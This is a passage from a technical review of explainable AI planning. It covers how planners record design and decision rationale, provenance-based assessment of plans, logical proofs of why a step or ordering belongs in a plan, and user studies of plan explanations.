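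Nonlin-DR's record has a different weakness. The planner never tried putting C onto B, so there were no failures to summarise. The objection is also weaker for a planner that chooses by comparing estimates, because its full reason may be as short as "this method costs £300 less".

Wickler and colleagues made an exception for choices that were forced or that a user made. Nonlin-DR's two real reasons both concerned forced choices. Forced choices are common in hierarchical planning because methods have preconditions. Rizzo and colleagues describe a planner that may select a method by checking which are applicable, or by applying several and comparing the results. The record must include the conditions that ruled out other methods and, if more than one was applicable, the comparison between them.

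Users can have reasons for their choices that no search would find. In the turbine project, a QOC record could have listed new blades as an option the engineers rejected, along with their reason. Wickler and colleagues were adopting "What are the criteria?" as one of their question types for issues. A planner that asked the engineers this question would be asking directly for decision rationale.

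The difficulty is that people have to take the trouble to answer. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) concluded in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* that recorded design reasons must be organised by relevance to the task at hand. For planning, this suggests asking the engineers about the blades when they make the decision, instead of sending them a form when the plan is complete.

Prodigy/Analogy's developers connected it to ForMAT, a tool for planning military deployments. In *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning*, Veloso et al. describe how users specify objectives and link them as they plan. The system stores these links as rationale and uses them to suggest similar past plans and possible changes, so users get some immediate benefit from recording their reasons.

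### Turning a search into an explanation

Extracting an answer from a planner's log can still require an expert. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) assesses CHIMP, a hierarchical planner for a service robot that does jobs such as serving coffee with sugar. CHIMP's log records what the planner did and why, so it can be used to answer a wide range of questions. The answers are reliable because they come directly from the planner's own records, but developers have to extract them by hand.

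A language model could do some of this work. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, using a planner that isn't hierarchical. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures, runs more simulations of promising actions and keeps running averages of the results. This avoids the problem of 40 unrelated failures by combining them into a score, but the score doesn't show what went wrong.

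In their system, a language model, Llama 3.3, identifies which state and action the user is asking about. A set of rules, with some human involvement, checks whether the saved search has enough evidence. If not, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point. The language model then writes an answer from the statistics. Answers that use the extra simulations are partly derived explanations, because they cite evidence produced after the planner chose.

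Lu and colleagues tested the system with 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The rules correctly classified the evidence as sufficient or insufficient every time. The language model identified the right action in 15 cases, and 15 of the final answers included all the key evidence the researchers were looking for. The researchers did not check whether the reasoning was sound, and they have not yet tested the system with users.

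Their sample answer shows why the difference matters. A user asks why the agent went left, and the answer correctly gives the reason that left had the best average score, −0.733 over 363 visits. It then gives high risk, 34.1%, as the reason the agent rejected down, but later lists the risk as 78.4% for down and 58.4% for left. If the first figure were right, down would have been the safer move. The answer also omits up, so the user can't tell whether the planner considered it. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and a newer model might avoid these mistakes, but a user would still need the original statistics to be sure.

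*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) takes a more restrictive approach that needs no language model to find the reasons. BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents choose actions using a tree of goals and ways to achieve them, much like a tree of tasks and methods. The tree's author labels each choice to show whether the agent picks any available option, takes the first available option in a fixed order, or never has more than one option available.

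In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It goes to the kitchen, using its own staff card to get in. The explanation for fetching the card has six parts, including that the colleague was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks only why it took its own card instead of borrowing one, the two parts that remain are that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

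Winikoff's method can report a preference the planner did not have if the author chooses the wrong label. If several options were available and the label allows the agent to pick any of them, the method infers that the agent preferred the one it took. With that label, it would report that Nonlin-DR preferred to put C on the table, whereas with the fixed-order label it would correctly report no preference.

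Winikoff also tested explanations on people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The final analysis included 104 participants, who received full explanations, shorter ones that compared the action with an alternative, or none. The shorter explanations produced more trust than the full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none, even though both systems were designed to be trustworthy and their decisions were sound. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated.

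## How people checked plans with recorded reasons

Polyak and Tate argued in 1998 that including the rationale in a plan helps the planning process in several ways. Most of the evidence came from software, such as planners that repaired a plan with less work or solved a second problem faster than the first. There is less evidence about people. Researchers have built rationale records for military staff, spacecraft engineers and intelligence analysts, but have seldom measured whether the records helped them catch more mistakes.

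### What planning partners tell each other

In the train-scheduling conversations that Ferguson and Allen used, nobody conveyed a plan as a bare list of actions. Speakers picked a subgoal to work on, confirmed the suggestions they accepted and asked for clarification of those they hadn't fully understood. Acknowledgements, clarifications and confirmations made up almost half of the speech in an early batch of the recordings.

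Much of planning together is therefore checking that the other person has the same plan in mind. Ferguson and Allen concluded that a program that plans with people needs to know why each action is in the plan, just as a program that monitors or repairs plans does. For example, someone who hears "send the engine north" can't usefully object until they know what the engine is for.

The conversations are weaker evidence for written records. Both speakers were people who could ask for a reason when they needed one. The reasons in a stored record have to be chosen before anyone asks, and the recordings don't show how well those reasons would answer the questions that come up.

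In *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, Tate later described real planning as much a social activity as a computational one. He listed a shared plan format with embedded rationale among the features that make planning intelligible to people, and expected the format to improve both the plans and people's shared understanding of them. He based this expectation on experience with planners and reported no test of it.

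### Evacuating an imaginary island

In the 1990s, the Edinburgh group applied O-Plan, the planner Currie and Tate had introduced, to military logistics. Its main test case was the evacuation of civilians from Pacifica, an island researchers had invented so they could demonstrate and publish their work without using secret data.

Military staff call a candidate plan a course of action. According to the group, existing systems usually let staff think through only one course of action fully and treated the alternatives as poor relations. O-Plan was meant to help them develop several, estimate whether each was feasible, and refine the best. The user worked with three windows:

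- A task menu let the user set the task and control the authority to plan it and to carry out the plan.
- A plan view showed the actions as a network or a bar chart.
- A world view, such as a map or an animation, showed the state of the island at chosen points in the plan.

Users changed a plan by adding constraints. Together, the interface's windows would have helped someone check where the lorries would be on the second morning, or whether two convoys needed the same road. The group's description of the interface covers viewing and changing the plan, but mentions no command for asking why a lorry takes one road and not another. O-Plan's goal structure held part of the answer, but it was used mainly by the program that carried out the plan.

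The group demonstrated O-Plan producing evacuation plans for Pacifica and a second program adapting them as the simulated situation changed. The group reported no trial in which military staff checked those plans.

### Six planners and a hostage crisis

*Co-OPR* (Tate, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2006) describes how military planners tried I-X, O-Plan's successor, in a simulated hostage crisis at the US Joint Forces Command in Virginia in November 2004. The planners had to consider diplomatic and economic measures as well as military ones. They used I-X alongside Compendium, a program for mapping the questions, options and arguments that come up in a meeting.

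A trained operator entered the discussion into Compendium as it happened, on a map that everyone in the room could see. One option was to put political pressure on a cabinet member in the government holding the hostages, and the operator recorded arguments for and against different ways of doing so. Each course of action had its own worksheet. A table compared all the courses of action against the mission's objectives and linked back to the worksheets, so a planner who doubted an entry could return to the discussion behind it. The operators also tagged doubtful information as unreliable intelligence and collected it in one place for inspection.

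A second operator ran I-X, translated questions from the discussion into the planner's formal language, and passed back options based on standard military procedures.

Six planners rated the tools afterwards. Five agreed that the tools had helped them identify possible courses of action, and one disagreed. Only three agreed that the tools had made them aware of consequences they hadn't thought of, a question closer to checking a plan. Two disagreed and one had no opinion. Participants in the exercise also asked to use Compendium instead of PowerPoint for the next part, although this had not been planned.

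Another group of planners worked at the same time without the tools, but Tate and colleagues don't report how the two groups compared. The ratings therefore can't show whether recorded arguments led to better choices. The ratings also cover everything the tools did, including the maps and the suggested procedures, and the trial lasted only one day.

### When a spacecraft fails a test

The European Space Agency (ESA) commissioned Optimum-AIV, a tool for planning the assembly, integration and verification of spacecraft. A team that included the Edinburgh group built it.

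The job needs recorded reasons because one team often takes over another's plan during a long project. Parrod and Valera, in *Optimum-AIV, A Planning Tool for Spacecraft AIV*, also report that ordinary scheduling tools made shared resources so hard to manage that some engineers simply put one activity after another. Suppose two tests need the same vibration table, and someone fixes their order to avoid a clash. If a second table later becomes available, nobody can tell from the schedule that the tests could now run together.

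Parrod and Valera wrote that planning tools should keep track of decisions and explain the rationale behind the links between activities. The developers' own paper, Arentoft, Parrod and colleagues (1991), in *OPTIMUM-AIV*, sets out what the tool would store:

- how the plan satisfies each required state of the spacecraft, and what other ways of satisfying it were considered
- why activities come in a certain order, and the purpose of each activity or link added to the plan
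- the user's decisions when resolving conflicts, with the justification for each.

This combines causal rationale with some decision rationale, including the rejected options that Nonlin's tables left out. Users could also add notes on how an activity went or how well a resource worked, which would help whoever planned the next spacecraft.

The main purpose was to repair plans. When a test fails, engineers need to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because they have already booked facilities and agreed dates with other organisations. Arentoft and colleagues expected the stored decisions to help them find alternative activities, constraints they could relax, and work they could bring forward. If the vibration table broke down, for example, the record might show that the engineers had considered another laboratory and turned it down only because of the cost. The engineers would make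 the repair themselves, with the tool's help.

The 1991 paper describes a design, because the developers did not expect to deliver the software until that September. Tate (1996), in *Responsive Planning and Scheduling Using AI Planning Techniques*, describes the deployed system as recording users' decisions on alternatives, in almost the same words as the 1991 paper. Parrod and Valera report that Matra-Marconi Space used the tool to plan the production of equipment bays for the Ariane 4 rocket. Several bays could be in production at once, competing for staff and materials. ESA was also running pilot projects.

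Evidence that anyone used the recorded reasons is missing. The Ariane managers gave four main grounds for choosing Optimum-AIV:

- It could describe many kinds of constraint.
- It helped to resolve conflicts over resources.
- It let managers compare scenarios on screen.
- It handled the schedule and the allocation of equipment together.

The list does not include recorded rationale. The stored decisions may still have helped when a test failed, but neither Tate nor Parrod and Valera describe an engineer consulting those decisions.

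### Reasons for crossing a river

The International Technology Alliance, a research programme funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, looked more closely at the reasons people give. *Improving Shared Understanding in Multilevel Planning* (Dorneich and Mott, 2009) summarises a September 2008 exercise that tested the Collaborative Planning Model. This format for exchanging plans between coalition forces can record assumptions and reasons as well as tasks and resources.

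Two planners each worked out part of a larger plan, which included seizing a river crossing. They produced a steady stream of reasons, some of which people recorded by hand. One planner had to choose a unit to secure each bank. For the near bank, the planner chose an armoured squadron, because it was the strongest unit available and the enemy had to be removed. The far bank was harder to reach, and the planner chose an infantry company. In 2009, the alliance's researchers turned the reasons for that choice into a diagram with three steps:

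1. There is no bridge. Assuming that this won't change in time, the armoured squadron can't be used.
2. Assuming that all the relevant information is available, the infantry company is the best remaining unit.
3. The commander accepts this, so the infantry company gets the task.

The diagram separates the claim that the infantry is best from the decision to use it. New evidence can overturn the claim, but the decision belongs to the commander, who could have accepted the claim and still chosen differently. A reviewer can see which facts to check and whom to ask about the decision. If engineers finish a bridge early, the first step no longer holds and the choice of infantry needs to be reconsidered.

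The researchers also tested whether the software could follow a chain of reasons across two planners' plans. They created a conflict over resources by adding durations to the other planner's tasks and an artificial link from the infantry to the time needed on the far bank. When they loaded the conflict back into the first planner's plan, the software could trace it to the choice of infantry and the assumptions behind that choice. The planners took no part in this test, so it does not show that a planner would resolve the conflict any sooner.

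The researchers compared free text with structured text and diagrams. Free text is the easiest for a planner to write, but a program can do little with it. A program can analyse structured reasons and help check the plan, but someone has to enter them correctly or build an interface that makes this easy. The researchers did not know which form would suit military planners, especially during operations. They proposed experiments to measure how much work it took to record reasons, how useful the reasons were to other planners and how well those planners understood them.

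A year later, Patel, Dorneich and colleagues (2010), in *Making Plans Alive*, still described planning as a very human activity with little technical support.

### Testing a plan by withdrawing an assumption

A reviewer who doubts the assumption about the bridge will want to know what else depends on it. Hayes-Roth, Hayes-Roth and colleagues had built prototypes at the RAND Corporation that could answer this question (*Planners' Workbench*, 1981). In their example, a company moves a bulldozer by the coast road because that is the shortest route, shorter routes are faster, and travel time is the main cost. If fuel prices rise, the dispatcher can enter a command to refute the claim that travel time is the main cost. The program then works through the consequences and no longer recommends either the coast road or the inland one.

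The program should not have marked as false the claim that the coast road was usually the most efficient. The claim had lost its recorded reason, but it could still be true, since the shortest road may well use the least fuel too. A dispatcher who took the program's result literally would not send out the bulldozer.

Someone also had to type every reason into the RAND prototypes. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, extended a hierarchical planner, Shop3, to record much of this information by itself. Provenance means information about where something came from and who or what produced it. As Shop3 decomposes tasks, it records three things:

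- which earlier action or starting fact supplies each precondition
- which method or action definition each part of the plan came from
- which source, such as a map or a sensor, each fact came from.

The first of these builds on earlier work on repairing Shop3's plans. The third requires the system that sets up the planning problem to label each starting fact with its source. Shop3 can also infer new facts using logical rules, so the researchers made it trace each inferred fact back to the facts it was inferred from.

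Another program turns the record into a graph with three kinds of node: entities (beliefs, goals and information sources), activities (the planned actions) and agents (the people or machines that perform them). Links lead from the sources, through beliefs and actions, to the goals.

In Friedman and colleagues' example, the goal is to transmit a high-resolution image of a site. The plan includes an aircraft and a ground rover, either of which can do this alone. The beliefs behind the plan come from an elevation map and a terrain map. An analyst has given the elevation map a confidence of 0.80 and the terrain map only 0.20.

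For each node *m*, the program works out its "environment", a list of sets of starting points, any one of which is enough to support it:

*E*(*m*) = {*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ}

In simplified form, the goal has two such sets:

- *S*₁ = {elevation map, aircraft}
- *S*₂ = {elevation map, terrain map, rover}

The elevation map is in both because each vehicle takes its picture from a point where the site should be visible, and the belief that it is visible comes from that map. To see what happens without some set of items *N*, the program keeps only the sets that contain none of them:

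*E*(*m*)/*N* = {*S* ∈ *E*(*m*) : *N* ∩ *S* = ∅}

If no sets remain, the node has lost all its support, so at least one item in *N* was necessary. The program computes the environments in advance, so each check is very fast.

It also estimates confidence. An action that needs several things gets the lowest of their confidence values, and a goal with several alternative routes gets the highest. The aircraft's route therefore has a confidence of 0.80 and the rover's 0.20, so the goal has 0.80. These rules give the following results:

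| What the analyst withdraws | Route that remains | Confidence in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both | 0.80 |
| Terrain map | Aircraft | 0.80 |
| Aircraft | Rover | 0.20 |
| All picture-taking actions | None | No support |
| Elevation map | None | No support |

Friedman and colleagues demonstrate withdrawing the terrain map, the aircraft and the picture-taking actions. The result for the elevation map follows from the same dependencies and is the easiest for an analyst to miss. A single bad map could defeat both vehicles assigned to the same job, although the list of actions makes them look like backups for each other.

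Analysts can test assumptions in a similar way. For instance, using a GPS reading as the rover's position assumes that the GPS unit is on the rover. Once someone attaches this assumption to the sensor, the system can list every belief and action that depends on the assumption.

The confidence values need more caution because they can overstate the chance that all the facts behind an action are true. If an action depends on three independent facts and each is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%, but the system would still give the action a confidence of 0.80. Friedman and colleagues note that Bayesian methods, which calculate with probabilities, could be used instead.

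The graph contains only the finished plan, so it doesn't show why Shop3 rejected another action. An analyst who withdraws the elevation map learns that this plan fails, but not whether a different plan would work. Friedman and colleagues suggest that recording the planner's decision points could provide some of this missing information.

They demonstrated the system on simple plans and report no trial with analysts. They also warn that their display would not be easy to follow for a full plan with hundreds of nodes, which would include the turbine overhauls that Nonlin planned in the 1970s. They mainly claim that tracking provenance helps people interpret a plan without making the planner less efficient. Their examples make the benefit to people plausible, but they report no measurements of that benefit or of the planner's efficiency.

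### The cost of writing reasons down

Shop3 makes recording easy for whoever is using the planner, but other people still have to label the sources, rate their reliability and write down assumptions such as the one about the GPS unit. It can record only what reaches the planner, so a commander's reason for accepting a recommendation, or an engineer's for turning down a laboratory, is lost unless someone writes it down.

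Wickler and Tate (2007) give a rough idea of how long such work can take. In 2006, two of I-X's developers played the director and the controller of a military rescue centre during a simulated operation. Observers sorted the developers' activities into gathering information, making sense of it, making decisions, and housekeeping. Housekeeping took around two-fifths of the total time, and the other three took about a fifth each.

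Recording reasons was only part of the housekeeping, which also included setting up the centre, logging calls and writing a report for the next duty officer. Real rescue centres also have paperwork, but Wickler and Tate had no figures from one for comparison. The two developers also knew the software well. In the hostage exercise, the planners had needed trained operators to enter their discussion and run I-X, and the scenario had taken six months to plan and model.

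When messages interrupted the two developers, I-X's structured list of tasks usually helped them resume their work without gathering the same information again. Wickler and Tate also expected the list to help a new shift see what had been done and what was still under way. The system was less helpful when new information undermined an earlier decision. In one case the developers had to abandon a decision completely and recall the rescuers, relying mostly on their own experience.

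Recorded reasons often help people other than those who wrote them. A duty officer who logs a decision at the end of a shift already knows the reason, but the next officer needs to be told. Recording is therefore hardest to justify for a short operation that one team plans and carries out by itself, and easier to justify for a spacecraft, whose plan may pass to engineers who never met the people who wrote it. None of these projects reported measuring the benefit, which would mean giving two groups the same flawed plan, only one of them with the reasons, and counting the mistakes each group found.

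## Proving why a step belongs in a finished plan

If a program can work out from the plan why a house needs a basement floor, nobody has to write the reason down. PRIAR had already worked out which steps supplied conditions to which others, but it used the results to repair plans. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) wanted to help the person who has to carry out the plan. Their program turns a hierarchical plan into logical statements and answers a question about the plan by finding a proof.

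### From the basement floor to the house

The program uses three kinds of statement:

- CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) means that step *s* supplies condition *p* to step *s*′. CR stands for causal relation.
- DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) means that *s* came from decomposing task *s*′ with method *m*. DR stands for decomposition relation.
- Nec(*s*) means that the plan needs *s*.

The first kind comes from the causal links the planner keeps in the plan. The second kind is harder to get, because a finished plan no longer contains the tasks the planner decomposed. The program takes this information from the planner's history, so its explanations are partly recorded and partly derived. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool based on this work, needs both the plan and the sequence of changes that produced it.

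Any of four rules can establish that the plan needs a step:

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | ∃*g* CR(*s*, *g*, goal) ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The step makes one of the goals true |
| Supply | ∃*s*′, *p* [CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′)] ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The step supplies a condition to a needed step |
| Request | DR(*s*, *m*ₜₒₚ, top) ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The user asked for this task |
| Decomposition | ∃*s*′, *m* [DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′)] ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The step came from decomposing a needed task |

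In the request rule, "top" is an imaginary task whose only method, *m*ₜₒₚ, contains whatever the user asked for. The supply and decomposition rules each apply only if the other step is also needed, so a proof continues until it reaches a goal or the user's request.

Suppose someone asks why the house plan includes pouring the basement floor. With the statements from Tate's 1976 version of the plan, one proof has four steps:

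| To prove | Statement from the plan | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nec(pour basement floor) | CR(pour basement floor, basement floor laid, lay finished flooring) | Supply |
| Nec(lay finished flooring) | DR(lay finished flooring, DECOR, DECORATE) | Decomposition |
| Nec(DECORATE) | DR(DECORATE, BUILD, BUILD HOUSE) | Decomposition |
| Nec(BUILD HOUSE) | DR(BUILD HOUSE, *m*ₜₒₚ, top) | Request |

DECOR and BUILD are the names of the methods. In English, the basement floor has to be there before anyone can lay the finished flooring, the flooring is part of decorating, and decorating is part of building the house, which the user asked for. NOAH's chain of answers also ended at the user's request, with "ask the boss".

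The decomposition rule also justifies varnishing the floors as part of DECORATE, even though nothing else in the house plan uses varnished floors.

### Why one step comes before another

Seegebarth and colleagues have separate rules for explaining the order of steps, because a proof that the plan needs painting doesn't show why painting comes after the flooring. These rules compare the starts and ends of steps, written *s*⁻ and *s*⁺. They treat an action as instantaneous, so its start and end are the same. If one action supplies a condition to another, the first must end before the second starts.

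In the house plan, flooring and painting share no condition, but a proof can go through the plumbing:

1. Flooring⁺ < plumbing⁻, because the finished plumbing needs the flooring.
2. Plumbing⁻ = plumbing⁺, because installing the finished plumbing is an action.
3. Plumbing⁺ < painting⁻, because painting needs the finished plumbing.
4. Therefore flooring⁺ < painting⁻.

No such proof exists for carpentry and painting, in either direction.

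Compound tasks need weaker rules than actions because they can overlap. DECORATE supplies the painted walls that INSTALL SERVICES needs for the final electrical work, while INSTALL SERVICES supplies the plumbing that DECORATE needs for painting. Under the rule for actions, each task would have to finish before the other began. For two compound tasks, the program therefore infers only that the supplier starts before the other task ends (*s*⁻ < *s*′⁺).

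Some orderings exist only to keep a step from interfering with a causal link. In the stepladder example, painting the ceiling supplies nothing to painting the ladder, so no chain of causal links explains why the ceiling comes first. The planner therefore has to record that it moved a step to protect a link. Seegebarth and colleagues store this as Dem (demotion) if the planner moved the interfering step before the link, and Pro (promotion) if it moved the step after the link.

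A method's author may specify an ordering without giving a condition to justify it, as with many orderings in the turbine overhaul plans. No published rule covers these orderings. The program would find no proof for them, just as for carpentry and painting, even though the method requires them. To tell the two cases apart, the program would need another kind of statement for orderings that come from methods.

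### Removing orderings that the plan doesn't need

Many newer planners output a single sequence of actions, which adds orderings that neither the methods nor the conditions require. In *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy*, Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) remove these orderings afterwards, which is called deordering. In their example, a firefighting plan sends out the ground crew before the helicopter, although neither action affects the other.

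Their simpler technique, HTN-PRF, checks every pair of actions in the sequence. It keeps the order if a method requires it, or if any of these is true:

- The earlier action makes true something that the later one needs.
- The earlier action makes true something that the later one makes false.
- The earlier action needs something that the later one makes false.

It drops the other orderings, then restores any that follow from the ones it kept. In a printed sequence for the house, it would permanently drop "carpentry before painting". It would also drop "flooring before painting" at first, because the two actions don't affect each other directly, but then restore it because the plumbing has to come between them.

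The second technique, HTN-MaxSAT, looks for the largest set of orderings it can drop together. The resulting plan must keep every ordering that comes from a method, and each condition must have a supplier whose effect no other action undoes before the condition is needed. HTN-MaxSAT can sometimes drop more orderings than HTN-PRF because it needs only one supplier for each condition, whereas HTN-PRF keeps an ordering for every earlier action that could supply it.

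Togarepi and colleagues tested both on 71 problems from a 2023 planning competition:

| Domain | Problems | Orderings removed by HTN-PRF | Orderings removed by HTN-MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| Rover | 4 | 18% | 27% |
| Satellite | 25 | 28% | 28% |
| Transport | 11 | 12% | 12% |
| Um-Translog | 22 | 6% | 6% |
| All | 71 | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The longest chain of actions that had to run one after another also became about 11% shorter on average.

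Togarepi and colleagues wanted more flexible plans and don't discuss explanations, but their results are relevant to answering "why before?" About one in ten orderings in these plans was unnecessary. A program that explained the original sequence without checking whether each ordering was needed might invent reasons for the unnecessary ones.

The orderings that remain don't all have good explanations either. If an ordering comes from a method, the program can only report that the method requires it, even if the method's author chose it arbitrarily. The PCP plans kept every ordering, but some of those may have no reason that someone could check. HTN-MaxSAT also never reverses an ordering. If putting an action either before or after two others would repair a clash, the program keeps whichever order the original plan used. The action can't run at just any time, but the opposite order might also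 have worked.

### Needed in this plan, but replaceable

Calling a step "necessary" can overstate what a proof establishes. Seegebarth and colleagues point out that a different plan for the same problem might not contain the step. The proof that the plasterers need the wiring would be almost the same whether the planner had chosen the fast method or the slow one, so, like Nonlin's goal structure, it can't explain the choice.

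Seegebarth and colleagues describe a necessary step as one that can't be removed without making the plan impossible to execute. That description is too strong for a step whose only reason is the decomposition rule. If the builder skips the varnishing, every other action in the house plan can still go ahead, but the plan no longer does everything that DECORATE's method requires.

A hybrid planner (one that combines methods with causal links) adds a step only by decomposing a task or to supply a condition. The program can therefore follow any chain of reasons upwards until it reaches a goal or the user's request, and it never hits a dead end. However, this means that even wasteful steps have proofs.

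The Sussman anomaly shows how this can happen. Suppose Nonlin-DR had moved block C onto B and only then to the table. Both moves would pass the test, and each proof would look correct on its own, since the first move clears A and the second clears B. But the second is needed only because the first put C on B. Moving C straight to the table would have left both A and B clear.

### Enabling a step or making it necessary

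A valid proof can also get the purpose of a step backwards. *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* (Lindner and Olz, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must serve a coke from the fridge and leave coke in the fridge afterwards. The fridge holds only one coke, and the robot can refill it only when it is empty, so the robot serves the coke first and then refills the fridge. A proof can then justify serving the coke as a way to empty the fridge for refilling.

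The robot has to refill the fridge because serving the coke empties it, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. By the supply rule, the plan needs the serving step because it makes the refilling possible. An explanation based on this link would give the wrong reason for the step, that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge.

Lindner and Olz call facts that make an action possible "enablers" and facts that make it necessary "demanders". Suppose fact *e* is true just before action *A*ₜ in the plan *A*₀, …, *A*ₙ₋₁. Then *e* is a demander of *A*ₜ if, had *e* been false, the robot could have skipped *A*ₜ and still reached the goal using only some or all of the later actions in their original order. For example, the empty fridge is a demander of refilling, because the robot wouldn't have needed to refill the fridge if it had still contained a coke after the robot served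 one. A precondition that isn't a demander is a "proper enabler".

This test can find reasons that causal links miss. Suppose a robot passes too close to someone and then apologises. The robot could apologise at any time, so the apology has no precondition to satisfy and no causal link joins the two steps. The test still identifies passing too close as the reason for the apology, because otherwise the robot would have had no need to apologise.

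The explanation can also change with the wording of the goal. Suppose a robot moves a chair from an office to a hallway. If the goal is for the chair to be in the hallway, its initial location in the office only enables the move. If the goal is for the chair to be out of the office, that location makes the move necessary.

Lindner and Olz demonstrated the technique on a robot called TIAGo, which had to enter a lab without leaving the office exposed to noise. It asked someone to open the door, went through and asked someone to close it, explaining each step along the way. Working out the links and the wording for these three steps took 120 milliseconds. Longer plans could take far more work, because the number of combinations of later actions doubles with each extra action. Lindner and Olz proved that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every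 plan.

Their definition is for plans without methods, and it wouldn't work unchanged on the house problem. That problem has no goal facts, so a plan with no actions would count as reaching the goal, and every fact would be a demander of whatever action came next. A version for hierarchical plans would also have to check that the remaining actions still come from decomposing the user's task.

Lindner and Olz also leave one problem with causal links unsolved. If a robot serves coffee and a glass of water, both actions achieve the goal of providing a drink. A person would probably say the coffee was the drink and the water came with it, but nothing in the plan shows this.

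### Choosing and shortening an explanation

The basement floor has many other proofs, including some that go through the air conditioning and the plastering. If we count every route through the conditions in Tate's 1976 plan, the four rules give 25 proofs for the basement floor and 89 for excavating the site, but only one for varnishing. Early steps have more proofs because more of the plan depends on them.

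Seegebarth and colleagues found many more explanations per step in a plan for helping someone use a smartphone. The plan had 26 actions, and the planner had decomposed 21 tasks to produce it. They gave their program two seconds to find as many explanations as it could for each of these 47 steps. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, averaging 961, and finished the search for 37 of the steps. They left open how to pick the best explanation, but suggested considering its length, how important its steps are, and whether the user knows the tasks it mentions.

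One way to shorten an explanation is to move up the hierarchy. If a subtask supplies a condition to a step outside its parent task, the program can treat the parent as the supplier:

DR(*s*″, *m*, *s*) ∧ CR(*s*″, *p*, *s*′) ⇒ CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′)

A matching rule covers the task that receives the condition. In the house plan, these rules turn the link from painting to the final electrical work into a link from DECORATE to INSTALL SERVICES. PRIAR copied its validations up the hierarchy for a similar purpose.

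Seegebarth and colleagues do the same with facts. In their smartphone example, the goals for emailing a photo are that the photo is attached and the email is sent. Telling the user to send the photo because the goal is to have it attached to an email would be correct but unhelpful. The domain model therefore defines "photo transferred" as attaching the photo and sending an email, printing it and sending a fax, or attaching it and sending a picture message, so that the program can give transferring the photo as the reason.

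Another way to shorten an explanation is to leave out steps in the middle. Seegebarth and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is then not strictly a proof, although a user who knows the subject may be able to fill the gap. Lindner and Olz show that the shortened explanation can also be false. In their example, serving the coke leads to refilling the fridge, and refilling it achieves the goal of having coke there. If the refilling step is left out, the explanation becomes the false claim that serving the coke puts coke in the fridge.

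There is some evidence that people prefer to explain plans at a more abstract level. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked people to explain why one plan was better than another and found that they left out details of the problem. The researchers identified properties of these simplified problems that a program could use to produce its own.

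Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, tested how much detail people need when following a hierarchical plan. Participants built a bridge with two unusually shaped railings in Minecraft, and 20 to 25 people received each type of instruction.

| Instructions | Average time for first railing | Average time for second railing |
|---|---|---|
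| Block by block | 49 seconds | 38 seconds |
| "Build a railing" both times | 130 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Block by block first, then "build a railing" | 44 seconds | 18 seconds |

People worked faster from the name of a task when they already knew what it involved. Those who learned to build the first railing before getting the shorter instruction also rated the instructions more highly than those who were instructed block by block throughout.

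Participants building a house also took about three times as long to follow one-line instructions for the first two rows of the roof as they did to follow instructions for each block. Köhn and colleagues attributed this to a confusingly worded sentence about where a row should go. They tested instructions rather than reasons, but an explanation that consists only of "because it is part of DECORATE" also depends on the reader knowing what DECORATE includes.

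### Explanations for a home theatre

Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (2014), in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, used these proofs in an assistant that helps people connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. Each action plugs in a cable and passes a video or audio signal one stage further. If a user asks why a cable must go into the Blu-ray player, the assistant follows the causal links from that cable through the amplifier to one of the goals, getting the signal to the television. A text template for each rule can turn the proof into sentences.

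If a cable is broken, the assistant makes a new plan, which may be more complicated and need adapters. Bercher and colleagues thought explanations were especially important after a change like this, because users who don't understand it may stop trusting the system.

Fifty-nine people, assigned at random to two groups, took part in a test of the explanations. Everyone connected the same devices by following a fixed slide show that looked like the interactive assistant and included spoken and written instructions and photographs of the ports. One group also received two explanations at set points. The longer one traced the video signal from the player through an adapter and two cables to the television.

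| | No explanations (29 people) | Two explanations (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the setup met the requirements, out of 5 | 4.66 | 4.50 |
| Overall rating of the assistant, out of 30 | 27.4 | 25.8 |

Bercher and colleagues expected the explanations to make people more certain. Both averages were slightly lower instead, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the explanations helped or did harm. The first group already averaged 4.66 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

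Certainty was a questionable measure because some participants were completely certain even though they had forgotten to connect some cables. An explanation that made them doubt their work would have been useful, but their lower certainty would have counted against the explanations in this trial. Bercher and colleagues don't report whether the explanations helped anyone notice a missing cable.

They suggest several reasons for the result. Mistakes mattered little because people could switch the devices on to see whether they worked, so being made to think about the connections may have been annoying. Some participants may also have suspected that the experimenters were trying to convince them of something false. Only five people commented on the quality of the explanations. Four were positive, and one complained about the technical names of the cables.

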